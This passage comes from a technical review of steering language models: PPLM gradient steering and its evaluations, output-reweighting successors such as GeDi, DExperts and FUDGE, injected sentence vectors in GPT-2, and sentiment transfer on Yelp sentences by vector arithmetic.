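where $g$ is the weight on the steered distribution and $\beta$ makes the results add up to 1. Suppose two tokens have original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, steered probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and a weight of 0.9. The products are $0.3^{0.9} \times 0.8^{0.1} \approx 0.33$ and $0.7^{0.9} \times 0.2^{0.1} \approx 0.62$. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.35 and 0.65, close to the steered values.

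The correction is small here because both tokens were already plausible. It matters more when the original model gives a token almost no probability. If steering raises a token's probability from one in a million to 10%, the geometric mean lowers it to about 3%.

As a final filter, Dathathri and colleagues generated ten passages at a time, discarded repetitive ones, and kept the one with the highest classifier score. This reranking also works on unsteered text, so they tested it without steering as well.

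### The sentiment experiments

The sentiment classifier was trained on SST-5, a collection of film reviews that people had rated on a five-point scale. Few of the 15 test prompts had anything to do with films. They were short openings such as "The chicken", "The lake" and "The president of the country". Each version of the system generated three passages per prompt for each sentiment, 90 in all.

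Nine annotators compared passages in pairs, with three judging each pair. They marked which passage showed the target sentiment, with "both" and "neither" as options, and rated fluency from 1 to 5. A separate classifier, trained on a different set of film reviews, also scored the passages.

| System | Right sentiment (people) | Right sentiment (classifier) | Perplexity | Fluency (people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
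| GPT-2 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2 with reranking | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| PPLM without reranking | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| PPLM with reranking | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |
| CTRL | 76.7% | 96.6% | 37.4 | 3.54 |
| Weighted decoding | 18.9% | 52.2% | 31.7 | 3.67 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned for positivity (positive half only) | 13.3% | 77.8% | 217.3 | 3.31 |

The classifier assigned the target sentiment to 52.2% of unsteered GPT-2's passages, while people did so for only 19.3%. This is probably because the classifier had to label every passage positive or negative, so neutral passages received the target label about half the time, whereas people could answer "neither".

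Reranking ordinary GPT-2 samples worked about as well as the gradient updates, scoring 41.5% compared with 39.6%. Combining the two raised the score to 73.7%, which means much of PPLM's headline result depends on choosing the best of ten passages. The gradients alone helped much more with positive sentiment than negative, raising the positive score from 3.7% to 41.5% but the negative score only from 34.8% to 37.8%. These figures are rough because there were only 45 passages per sentiment.

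For topics, by contrast, reranking alone raised the share of on-topic passages only from 11.1% to 15.8%, while gradients alone raised it to 46.9%. Reranking can only choose among the passages that the model writes without steering, and few of those are about a given topic.

The gradient updates reduced fluency from 3.54 to 2.79, even though perplexity improved slightly. Reranking raised fluency to 3.29, still below the 3.65 for reranked GPT-2.

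The comparisons with other systems need more care, because PPLM's score varied with the system it was compared with. It scored 70.0% when annotators compared it with CTRL, 61.1% with weighted decoding, and 84.4% with the fine-tuned GPT-2. CTRL, the large model with built-in control codes, generated only one passage per opening and sentiment, so its lead over PPLM of 76.7% to 70.0% amounts to two passages out of 30. CTRL's 96.6% from the automatic classifier may partly reflect its style, since it was using its code for reviews and the classifier was trained on reviews.

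Weighted decoding multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's score, as in the calculation for "bland" and "tasty". It did no better than unsteered GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing the internal state works better than reweighting the output. But the problem may have been their classifier, which averages over the whole text, so one more token barely changes its score.

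Ziegler and colleagues had trained the fine-tuned GPT-2 on human judgements of positivity. It scores 13.3% in the main results but 26.7% in the appendix, both far below PPLM's 84.4%. The comparison covers only one fine-tuned model on half of the task, so it is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

PPLM could also follow a negative opening with positive text, though not always sensibly. Given "The food is awful" and a positive target, it continued "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!" and went on to praise a rock musical, drifting off the topic of food.

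### What recomputing the push costs

PPLM calculates new updates to the model's activations for every token. At ten updates per token, a 100-token passage needs 1,000 updates, each with its own passes through the network. A stored attribute vector needs to be calculated only once, and adding it to an activation takes almost no time.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) measured how much PPLM slows generation on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The model took 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 3.116 seconds with PPLM. At those speeds, a 256-token passage takes about 15 seconds without steering and 13 minutes with it. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found an even larger relative slowdown on the smaller GPT-2 Large, where 20 tokens took 0.094 seconds without steering and 25.39 seconds with PPLM, about 270 times as long.

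The extra computation lets PPLM adapt its push to the context. The classifier is a single layer, so its raw score always rises fastest in the same direction in the space of hidden states it reads. However, PPLM follows the gradient back through the language model to the stored keys and values, and that path depends on the text. The push after "the desserts were" can therefore differ from the push after "the waiter was". Dathathri and colleagues didn't compare PPLM with a fixed vector, so their experiments can't show how much this flexibility helps.

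### Acting on the output probabilities

Three later methods return to reweighting the output, with better estimates of the attribute. In *FUDGE* (2021), Yang and Klein train a classifier on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, and use it to reweight the 200 most probable next tokens. GeDi uses a small language model trained to write under a positive or a negative label. Running it once with each label and applying Bayes' rule gives a sentiment score for every possible next token. DExperts fine-tunes one small model on positive text and another on negative text, then adds the difference between their logits, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the original logits $z$, giving $z + \alpha(z^+ - z^-)$. If that difference is 1 for "tasty" and −1 for "bland", an $\alpha$ of 1 changes their logits from 1 and 2 to 2 and 1, and "tasty" rises from 27% to 73%.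 None of these methods needs gradients during generation or access to the main model's activations. GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 3.116 for PPLM, and DExperts took two to four times as long as the unsteered model. However, the methods require extra training, since GeDi and DExperts both need small language models for the attribute.

All three methods outperformed PPLM in their developers' own comparisons, though by very different margins. Krause and colleagues used the openings of book chapters, at least 150 characters long, as prompts and asked people to rate the positivity of the continuations from 1 to 5. Unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 3.18. PPLM scored 3.53 when steering toward positive text and 2.62 toward negative, while one version of GeDi scored 3.65 and 1.98. CTRL, which had done well in 2019, scored 2.86 for positive and 2.90 for negative, so it had no useful control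 over sentiment in book text.

Liu and colleagues found almost no effect from PPLM. On neutral prompts, 52.7% of continuations were positive when PPLM steered toward positive text, against 50.0% without steering and 94.5% with DExperts. PPLM's perplexity was 142, compared with 29 for the unsteered model, because a few of its outputs were extremely garbled. But they had chosen PPLM's settings in a small search on a different task, avoiding toxic text, and PPLM was too slow to repeat the search for sentiment. Their step size was 0.20, nearly seven times the original 0.03. The result shows that PPLM was fragile and slow to tune, but it probably understates what the method could do.

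Yang and Klein compared FUDGE with PPLM on topic control, without reranking. People judged 74% of FUDGE's passages to be on topic and 45% of PPLM's. In another test, the systems had to finish rhyming couplets in iambic pentameter, and PPLM never succeeded. Yang and Klein suspect that GPT-2's last hidden layer doesn't hold information about metre and rhyme in a form that PPLM's small classifiers can easily use. A classifier can only steer toward an attribute it can detect. These results weaken the conclusion that Dathathri and colleagues drew from weighted decoding, because they show that reweighting the output works well with a suitable classifier.

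### What has replaced PPLM

All of these comparisons used GPT-2 or models of its generation, which had learned only to continue text. Developers now train most models to follow written instructions, and for an attribute as simple as sentiment, a plain request usually works. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, had people rate the positivity of continuations from 1 to 10. An instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral scored 8.11 when the prompt asked for positive sentiment and 7.49 when FUDGE replaced that request. Text written by one of the researchers scored 8.04. DExperts scored 7.39 on the version of Mistral without instruction tuning. They did not test PPLM, but it had already performed worse than both methods on older models.

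Among methods that change activations, stored attribute vectors have largely replaced PPLM because applying them takes so little compute. Gradient methods are still used in forms that need less compute than PPLM. *Beyond Linear Steering* (Oozeer, Marks and colleagues, 2025) trains a small classifier on the activations of one layer and, during generation, moves those activations along the classifier's gradient. The gradient passes only through the small classifier, so the language model needs no backward pass. The classifier has two hidden layers, so the direction can change with the activation, whereas a single-layer classifier would give the same direction every time, as a stored vector does.

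Oozeer and colleagues tested steering by classifier gradients on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, targeting up to three tones or debating styles at once. It beat averaged difference-of-means vectors for every model and number of targets. Most of that evidence comes from another classifier applied to the steered model's final-layer activations. A language model's judgments of the text itself matched that classifier's results in only 10 of the 15 cases where the classifier had found the largest differences.

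Other researchers keep stored vectors but adapt their use to the text. *IDEEA* (2026) describes a method that selects a direction for each input without training, and *FineSteer* (2026) distinguishes a single global vector from one that depends on the user's query. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) controls timing with a gate that determines at each token whether to use part of a fixed steering budget.

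## Vectors that make a model produce one given sentence

Under Subramani's strict definition, a sentence vector succeeds only if greedy decoding returns exactly the target sentence, whereas PPLM steers toward an attribute that many different texts can have.

Researchers looked for these vectors to find out whether a frozen language model could serve as a general-purpose text generator that other networks control. *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani and Suresh, 2020) gives the example of translation from Kurdish, for which few training pairs exist. A small network that takes Kurdish input could output a vector that makes a frozen English model write the translation, but only if such vectors exist.

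### Finding the vector

The search changes only the vector $z$. For a target sentence with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it looks for

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z)$$

In their 2022 work on GPT-2, Subramani and colleagues searched as follows:

1. Fill $z$ with random numbers.
2. Run the model on the target sentence, adding $z$ to the activations at a chosen layer.
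3. Compute the loss $L$, which is high when the model gives the target's tokens low probability.
4. Work backwards through the frozen model to get the gradient of $L$ with respect to $z$.
5. Move $z$ a small step against the gradient and return to step 2, for at most 500 rounds.

Their printed pseudocode has a plus sign in step 5, which would increase the loss and make the target less likely. The text describes gradient descent with Adam, a standard optimiser, so the plus sign is evidently a misprint. Leaving out Adam's rescaling of the gradient, the update with learning rate $\eta$ should be

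$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

The vector is tested by giving the model only $z$ and a start-of-sentence token, then generating text with greedy decoding. This is harder than the search, in which the model was always given the correct earlier tokens. In the test, it continues from its own output, so one wrong token can make the rest of the sentence wrong.

If the loss summed over the whole sentence is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, every target token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding returns the sentence. Above that threshold, even a low average loss does not guarantee this. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) trained input vectors to make Llama-3.2-1B reproduce long passages. The model predicted 99.0% of the tokens correctly when given the correct earlier tokens, but only 0.2% when it decoded greedily,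 because the few errors fell on the first two tokens. To avoid this, they lengthened the target one token at a time, moving on only when the model reproduced everything so far.

### Recurrent networks in 2019

Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019), in *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, ran the first of these experiments on language models they had trained on news text. The models had two layers of LSTM units, which are recurrent units that read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Each unit stores two numbers, so a model with 1,024 units per layer has a memory of 4,096 numbers. They added the vector to this memory at every step.

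They tested 100 news sentences that the models had not seen in training, with ten random starting vectors for each. Exact match is the share of tokens that came out right, position by position. With a vector as long as the memory, the results were:

| Units per layer | Numbers in the vector | Exact match, model trained on 10 million sentences | Exact match, model trained on 50 million sentences |
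|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1,024 | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| 512 | 2,048 | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 95.0% | 99.0% |

Recovery improved with more training data even at the same vector length, so it depends on the quality of the model as well as vector length. Shorter vectors did much worse. On the best model, exact match fell to 75.0% with a vector of 2,048 numbers and to 12.5% with a vector of 128.

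In most settings, recovery fell towards zero for sentences longer than about 30 tokens, but it stayed at 80% or more for the largest model with a vector of at least 4,096 numbers. Once a model had written a wrong token, it rarely wrote a correct one afterwards.

The two larger models also recovered sentences from TED talks almost perfectly, although they were trained only on news. The largest model recovered many short sequences of random tokens, but recovery dropped quickly beyond 25 tokens. Subramani, Bowman and Cho took this as evidence that the vectors use the model's knowledge of language and do more than memorise. In his 2026 retrospective, Subramani puts the limit for nearly perfect recovery of random sequences at 28 tokens, and treats the same result as a sign of how much a vector can store.

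These vectors don't quite meet the strict definition, because the experiments used beam search, which here tracked five candidate texts at once, instead of greedy decoding. They were also hard to find. The Adam optimizer failed, with BLEU scores of 1 or less, so the search needed a slower method, nonlinear conjugate gradient.

### Where to add the vector in GPT-2

The search was much easier in a transformer. Subramani and Suresh used Adam to find one vector, which they added to the smallest GPT-2 at the embeddings, in every layer and before the output matrix. They reached an average BLEU of 98.37 on sentences of 5 to 100 words.

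In their 2022 study, Subramani and colleagues examined how much of this was necessary. They drew sentences from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. They sorted them into eight length ranges, from 5–10 words to 40–128, and took eight sentences per range from each source, 256 in all. BLEU compares the output with the target sentence, so a score of 100 means the two match.

| Where the vector is added | BLEU, added at every token position | BLEU, added at the first position only |
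|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the feed-forward block | 100 | 99.25 |
| All layers, after both blocks | 100 | 91.72 |
| Output head (just before the output matrix) | 6.72 | – |

Steering fails at the output head because the vector only adds a fixed bias to the logits. If $U$ is the output matrix, then $U(h + z) = Uh + Uz$. The bias $Uz$ can make "desserts" and "bland" more likely throughout the sentence, but it can't favor one in second place and the other in fifth. A vector added in the middle of the network avoids this limit because the layers above it also use the text so far.

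Adding the vector at only the first position can guide a sentence of a hundred words, because every later position can attend to the altered keys and values.

The learning rate complicates the comparison, because the runs for the embeddings and the output head used a rate of 0.01, while those for single layers used 1. But recovery was also poor at both ends of the stack with the higher rate, at 33.25 after the first attention block and 6.29 after the last feed-forward block, so position in the stack clearly matters.

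Subramani and colleagues suspect that embeddings fail because they capture only low-level information. That may not be the whole reason, because moving the vector up by a single feed-forward block raises BLEU from 33.25 to 97.68, with eleven layers still to come in both cases. The search may also be harder at the bottom of the model.

Newer models show a similar pattern near the output. *Progressive Cramming* tests Qwen3-8B after cutting it down to its first few layers and briefly retraining it to repair the damage. On average, one input vector could make the first layer alone reproduce 119 tokens, the first eight layers 625, and the full 36 layers 774. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) instead uses a fixed trained vector to replace the gains from reinforcement learning. The vector recovered most of the gain in the lower and middle layers but much less near the output.

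### Does the vector merely store the sentence?

Perfect recovery would be unremarkable if the vector were just a copy of the sentence in an odd format, and it has plenty of room for one. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an upper limit for the number of tokens $N$ that a vector of $d$ numbers with $b$ bits each can specify, given a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

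$$N \le \frac{d \cdot b}{\log_2 V}$$

A GPT-2 vector has 768 numbers of 16 bits each, and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the limit is nearly 790 tokens. The longest test sentences had 128 words. The vector takes up 1,536 bytes, compared with roughly 900 for a 128-word sentence, and is about fifty times as large as "the desserts were very bland."

To test the objection, Subramani and colleagues compared sentences from books with the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and with sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. If the vectors only stored tokens, the model would recover all three equally well. It recovered the real sentences best, followed by the shuffled ones and then the random ones. Subramani and Suresh had found the same tendency in 2020. In their results, random text had about five times the error of real text, although its BLEU was still high.

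These results show that the vector relies on the model's knowledge of language, but not that it represents meaning. A language model already predicts much of an ordinary sentence, and the vector has to supply only the rest. Shuffled text is less predictable, so the vector has to supply more of it. The gap between real and shuffled text is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the 2022 study's conclusion that the vectors encode word order.

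Kuratov and colleagues measured this division of labour with input vectors on newer models. They computed how many bits the model needed to specify a text without the vector ($H_{\text{LM}}$) and with it ($H_{\text{LM}+z}$). The difference is the information that the vector supplies:

$$C = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM}+z}$$

With a threshold of 99% accuracy, a single vector could make Llama-3.1-8B reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of book text but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector supplied nearly the same amount of information in both cases, about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. This is consistent with the vector holding a fixed amount of information and the model predicting the rest. The two amounts were proportionally further apart for the small Pythia-160M, at about 400 bits for books and 500 for random words.

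Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, report that they could get a model to repeat the text stored in an input vector but not to use it for any other task. Tarasov and colleagues found that such vectors also harm performance. When they placed one before the text it encoded and had Llama-3.1-8B choose the most plausible of four continuations, accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the original text was still in the input. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same place did little damage.

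Some evidence points the other way. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) trained two input vectors per text, which let Llama-3.1-8B output up to 724 tokens in a single pass, without taking its own output as input. Vectors for two continuations of the same opening were closer together than vectors for equally similar texts with different openings, so the vectors carried some information about the context. But text the model had generated was no easier to reproduce than other natural text, and Mezentsev and Oseledets suspect that the method relies mostly on low-level patterns. A follow-up, *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (2026), reports that both vectors contain semantic and syntactic information, to different degrees.

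These later studies all trained vectors at the input, while the 2022 vectors act in the middle of the network. The later results make it plausible that GPT-2's vectors recover sentences exactly by storing them, but they don't establish what those vectors contain.

### Fewer numbers in the vector

In another test, Subramani and colleagues limited the vector's size directly. They searched for vectors of 192, 384 or 576 numbers and used a fixed random matrix to expand them to the 768 that GPT-2 requires.

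| Numbers in the vector | 192 | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 43.43 | 83.29 | 93.93 | 100 |

Even the smallest vectors could recover short sentences, and the failures were mainly on long ones. The result gives an upper limit on how many numbers are needed, since 768 were enough for these sentences and a better search might need fewer. The failures on long sentences don't help to decide whether the vectors just store the sentences or represent their meaning, because smaller vectors that just stored sentences would also fail on the long ones first.

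### Between and around the vectors

Subramani and colleagues searched for vectors from eight random starting points for each of 64 book sentences. For 63 of them, all eight vectors produced the sentence. The average of a sentence's eight vectors worked nearly as well, with a BLEU of 99.4. This suggests that each sentence has a region of vectors that produce it, and that the vectors are not arbitrary codes, since a small change to an arbitrary code would probably produce nonsense.

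This is not true of every kind of vector. Kuratov and colleagues found that input vectors for the same 64-token text were scattered, and that every straight line they checked between two of them included points that produced errors. Mezentsev and Oseledets also found errors along straight lines, but could connect their solutions with slightly curved paths that avoided them.

The 2022 study also mixed the vectors of two different sentences, using

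$$z = (1 - w)\, z_1 + w\, z_2$$

with $w$ rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One pair of Yelp sentences went from "all was hot and good" to a complaint about a turkey sandwich. At 0.7 the output had already moved on to the sandwich but still called it "pretty darn good", and at 0.8 it became "kinda blah". Another pair began with a restaurant called Four Peaks, ended with a remark about being young, and passed through "four years ago".

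Most of the mixtures are grammatical, and some blend the content of both sentences. The grammar is partly due to GPT-2, which tends to produce fluent English unless the vector disrupts it too much. There are also only a few examples, and they are given without a score. In 2020 Subramani and Suresh showed a failure, where a mixture of two sentences made the model repeat "B-B-B" 24 times.

Sampling new vectors worked badly. Subramani and colleagues computed the mean and variance of each of the 768 numbers across 4,000 sentence vectors from Yelp reviews, then drew 24 new vectors by sampling each number independently from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. Only 5 of the 24 produced full sentences. The others produced single words or fragments, such as "kitchen" and "nomnomnom". None of the five sentences was about a restaurant, and one turned into a news report about refugees.

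The failure shows that the average and spread of each number are not enough to describe where useful vectors lie. The numbers in a vector presumably depend on one another, and drawing them independently loses those relationships. The study acknowledges that a sampler that captured them might do better. The test therefore doesn't contradict the results for mixtures, which stay on a line between two vectors known to work.

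### Soft prompts for the same task

Soft prompts, the trained vectors placed before the input, can also carry a sentence. Subramani and colleagues optimised soft prompts for the book sentences:

| Vectors in the soft prompt | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 81.7 | 94.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

Fifty prompt vectors contain 38,400 numbers, but they did slightly worse than a single injected vector with 768. The scores stop improving after ten prompt vectors, which suggests that they were limited by the difficulty of finding good values for the vectors rather than by the vectors' capacity.

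Later work supports that reading. Sastre and Rosá also had trouble with GPT-2, where a single input vector reproduced 11 of 20 texts of about 23 tokens and none of 20 texts of about 213. The same method reproduced all of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Model size isn't the only factor, since Kuratov and colleagues got 80 tokens from one vector on Pythia-160M, whose vectors have 768 numbers like GPT-2's, and 2,016 tokens from 32 vectors. The 2022 comparison is good evidence that injection was easier on GPT-2 with that search. It provides little evidence about larger models, and the later studies didn't test injected vectors.

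### Similar sentences and similar vectors

The best evidence that sentence vectors carry some meaning comes from a task for which nobody had optimised them. The STS-B data set contains pairs of sentences with human ratings of how similar they are. Subramani and colleagues found a vector for each sentence separately and compared the two by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

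$$\cos(z_1, z_2) = \frac{z_1 \cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1 \rVert\, \lVert z_2 \rVert}$$

On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the rank correlation with the human ratings was 52 for vectors from layer 7. It was only 26 for the average of GPT-2's final activations over each sentence, and 47 for the same average from BERT, a model built for analysing text. The search did not involve comparing sentences, so the similarity must come from how GPT-2 uses the vectors.

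Shared words may explain much of this. GloVe assigns each word a fixed list of numbers, and averaging these lists, which ignores word order, already gives a score of 43. A refined average that gives common words less weight has a Pearson correlation of 72, compared with 51 for the sentence vectors. Models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another also do better than the sentence vectors, with rank correlations of up to 77.

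## Changing a Yelp sentence's sentiment by vector arithmetic

If sentences with similar meanings have similar sentence vectors, a small change to a vector might turn a complaint into praise and leave its subject alone. Subramani and colleagues tried this on the Yelp data in 2022. Their method has four steps:

1. Take 100 negative and 100 positive sentences from the validation data and search for a sentence vector for each.
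2. Average the vectors of each group and subtract one average from the other.
3. Search for the sentence vector $z$ of the test sentence.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to $z$, and let GPT-2 write from the result with greedy decoding.

As equations, steps 2 and 4 are

$$z_{\Delta} = \bar{z}_{\text{target}} - \bar{z}_{\text{source}}$$

$$\hat{z} = z + \lambda\, z_{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is an average and $\lambda$ is the steering strength. To turn praise into a complaint, the same difference is used with its sign reversed.

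The method averages vectors to isolate sentiment. A sentence's vector also depends on its topic, its wording and the random numbers the search started from. These differ between sentences, so their effects largely cancel in an average, while anything the positive sentences share remains. But if one of the vector's 768 numbers has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across sentences, the difference between two averages of 100 sentences each still has a random error of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/100}$, or $0.14\sigma$.

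### An example with two numbers

Suppose a sentence vector has only two numbers. The first is positive for praise and negative for complaints, and the second measures how strongly the sentence is about desserts. Let "the desserts were very bland" have the vector (−1.2, 2.0), and let the difference between the averages be (3.0, −0.5).

With λ = 0.25, the sum is (−0.45, 1.875). The first number is still negative, so the model still writes "bland". With λ = 0.5, the sum is (0.3, 1.75), and the model writes "tasty". The vector changes steadily as λ increases, but the text stays the same until the first number passes zero at λ = 0.4.

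If a sentence's first number is $s$ and the first number of the difference is $d$, the sentiment flips at $\lambda = -s/d$. A harsher complaint with $s = -2.4$ would need $\lambda = 0.8$, so a single strength for a whole test set will be too weak for some sentences and needlessly strong for others. Too much strength does harm because the second number falls as the first rises. At $\lambda = 4$ the second number reaches zero, and the sentence is no longer about desserts.

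The numbers in a real sentence vector have no such labels, but there is still a threshold, because every vector within some radius of a sentence's own vector produces that sentence.

### Ten published examples

For the Yelp test, Subramani and colleagues added the vector after the self-attention block of layer 7, at the first token position only. They tried strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 10. They measured transfer accuracy with RoBERTa, a text-analysis model they had fine-tuned on the Yelp labels.

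They plotted accuracy against self-BLEU without listing the values, and described the result as comparable to earlier systems. They also printed a table of ten rewritten sentences, at strengths of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. It gives the first strength at which each output differed from its input.

| Input | First change at λ | Output at that strength |
|---|---|---|
| the taste is excellent! | 1.5 | the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter |
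| it was delicious! | 1.5 | it was a very bad night. |
| i highly recommend this place! | 2 | i was very disappointed. |
| it is always good to find quality local spots when traveling. | 1.5 | it is always good to find local spots when traveling. |
| the food is fresh and the environment is good. | 2 | the food is bad. |
| went here for the first time to try something new bad idea. | 0.5 | went here for the first time to try something new. |
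| if i could give them a zero star review i would! | 0.5 | if i could give them a star i would! |
| fries are n't worth coming back. | 0.5 | fries are good. |
| the desserts were very bland. | 1.5 | the desserts were very tasty. |
| my goodness it was so gross. | 2 | my goodness it was so good. |

Seven of the ten sentences were still unchanged at λ = 1, even though this strength moves the average negative vector exactly onto the average positive one. The distance between the two averages must therefore be small compared with the size of the region around a typical sentence's vector where the text stays the same.

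The best outputs are very good. For "my goodness it was so gross", the steered GPT-2 did better than the 2017 systems, which produced a remark about a husband's steak and "my goodness was so awesome". Other outputs change the sentiment but lose the content. "It was delicious!" becomes a remark about a bad night, and the sentence about fresh food loses its second half. The sentence about local spots loses only the word "quality" at λ = 1.5, but at λ = 2 it becomes "it was always going to be a long time". "The taste is excellent!" becomes "the taste is unpleasant" at λ = 2, so the repeated "bitter" appears only in a narrow range of strengths. A sentiment classifier would probably count the repetitive version as a success, and neither of the two scores measures fluency.

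The zero-star sentence fails in a different way. Steering removed "zero" and "review", and the output then stayed the same up to λ = 2. The new sentence isn't clearly praise, since wishing to give one star suggests that the customer is unhappy.

Subramani and colleagues judged that changes from negative to positive were more fluent and accurate than the reverse. The examples are consistent with this, since three complaints changed at λ = 0.5 and no positive sentence changed before 1.5. This may be partly because a complaint can become positive by losing its negative words, as when "bad idea" disappeared, whereas praise usually needs new words to become a complaint. PPLM's gradients also worked better toward positive sentiment, but Suzgun and colleagues found the opposite with prompted models, so the asymmetry doesn't hold for all language models.

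### The systems that steering matched

Subramani and colleagues compared their results with those of the 2017 cross-aligned autoencoder and three systems that, like theirs, use vector arithmetic. All four are autoencoders, in which one network compresses a sentence into a vector and another rebuilds the sentence from that vector.

Two of them come from *Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2019). The paper showed that nothing in an ordinary autoencoder's training makes it give similar sentences similar vectors. It can assign vectors to its training sentences almost at random, as long as it can recover each sentence, and arithmetic on such vectors has unpredictable effects. The paper instead used a denoising autoencoder, which deletes each input word with a probability of 0.3 and is trained to restore the original sentence. "The desserts were bland" and "the desserts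 were tasty" can then both reach the encoder as "the desserts were", so training moves their vectors closer together.

They trained it on Yelp sentences without sentiment labels. To make a sentence positive, they subtracted the average vector of 100 negative sentences from that of 100 positive ones and added the difference to the sentence's vector at strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2. At a strength of 1, the denoising version turned "the food is entirely tasteless and slimy" into "the food is tremendous and fresh". The plain version left the sentence unchanged until a strength of 2, where it produced "the food is entirely and beef", so GPT-2 is not the only model with such a threshold.

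The third system is AutoBot, which Montero, Pappas and Smith (2021) describe in *Sentence Bottleneck Autoencoders from Transformer Language Models*. It uses a frozen, pretrained RoBERTa as the encoder and trains only a single-layer decoder and a small part that compresses RoBERTa's output into one vector. Trained on books and Wikipedia alone, it did about as well at sentiment transfer as a denoising autoencoder trained on Yelp.

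All of these can be compared with a baseline that copies a share $c$ of the inputs and answers the rest with a canned line. Its accuracy is about $100 - 97.4c$ percent, because the classifier mislabels 2.6% of the copies, and its self-BLEU is roughly $100c$. The last column gives the self-BLEU this baseline would reach at the same accuracy.

| System | Strength | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Self-BLEU of the copying trick |
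|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-aligned autoencoder | – | 81.7% | 12.4 | 19 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.5 | 25.1% | 59.6 | 77 |
| Plain autoencoder | 2 | 57.5% | 27.4 | 44 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1 | 36.2% | 40.9 | 66 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.5 | 73.6% | 18.2 | 27 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 2 | 91.8% | 7.3 | 8 |
| AutoBot | most accurate setting | 95.6% | 11.9 | 5 |

Only AutoBot scores better than the trick, and its figures come from a separate evaluation with a different classifier. Unlike the real systems, the trick is useless in practice, but the comparison shows how low the standard was. "Comparable" in the 2022 study means comparable to systems that could not change sentiment regularly without losing most of a sentence's wording.

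A better autoencoder method already existed. Mai, Pappas and colleagues (2020), in *Plug and Play Autoencoders for Conditional Text Generation*, objected that a fixed difference of averages ignores the input. They froze a denoising autoencoder and trained a small network whose every layer adds an offset that depends on the current vector $y$:

$$y_{\text{new}} = y + V\,\sigma(W y)$$

Here $V$ and $W$ are trained matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training rewarded vectors that a sentiment classifier classified as positive, that stayed close to the original, and that a discriminator could not distinguish from the encoder's output. At its most accurate setting, this method reached 87.1% accuracy with a self-BLEU of 22.1, compared with 96.8% and 6.5 for the fixed difference on the same autoencoder. The copying trick would get a self-BLEU of only 13 at 87.1% accuracy. Mai and colleagues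 also found that the learned offsets preserved more content over the range of settings they plotted, although they tested only changes from negative to positive.

Their experiment is directly relevant to the 2022 method, which also moves every sentence by the same vector. A sentence about rude waiters may need a different change from one about bland desserts, and a single fixed vector can't provide both.

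### Stronger methods and a different test set

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that another group of methods did much better than all of these. Those methods borrow from machine translation without paired sentences, which commonly uses back-translation. The current model turns a complaint into praise, even if badly, and then learns to turn that praise back into the original complaint. Each round creates artificial sentence pairs that the model can learn from as if they were real translations.

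Subramani and colleagues decline to compare numbers because, they say, these methods train directly on the training data and report results for a different test set. The second reason is sound. They took 4,000 sentence vectors from their Yelp test set for the sampling experiment, so that test set can't be the 1,000 sentences with human rewrites that most later work uses. The different test sets make the size of the gap uncertain, but they give no reason to think steering would close it. The first reason doesn't cleanly separate the groups of methods, because the cross-aligned autoencoder trains on the same data.

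Subramani and colleagues include the system by Hu and colleagues in the stronger group, but its place there is doubtful. Human judges in 2017 rated it about equal to the cross-aligned autoencoder on meaning and sentiment combined.

### How many labels "unsupervised" involves

Subramani and colleagues call their method "fully unsupervised" and the cross-aligned autoencoder fully supervised. But both systems need sentiment labels, and neither learns from pairs of sentences. They differ in the number of labels, 200 for steering and several hundred thousand for the autoencoder. Some of the 200 sentences are probably neutral, since each takes its label from the whole review.

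Needing so few labels is still an advantage. Subramani and colleagues report that even 10 sentences per sentiment gave results competitive with the autoencoders. But the denoising autoencoder also needs only 200 labels, so the advantage over that system is not having to train an autoencoder.

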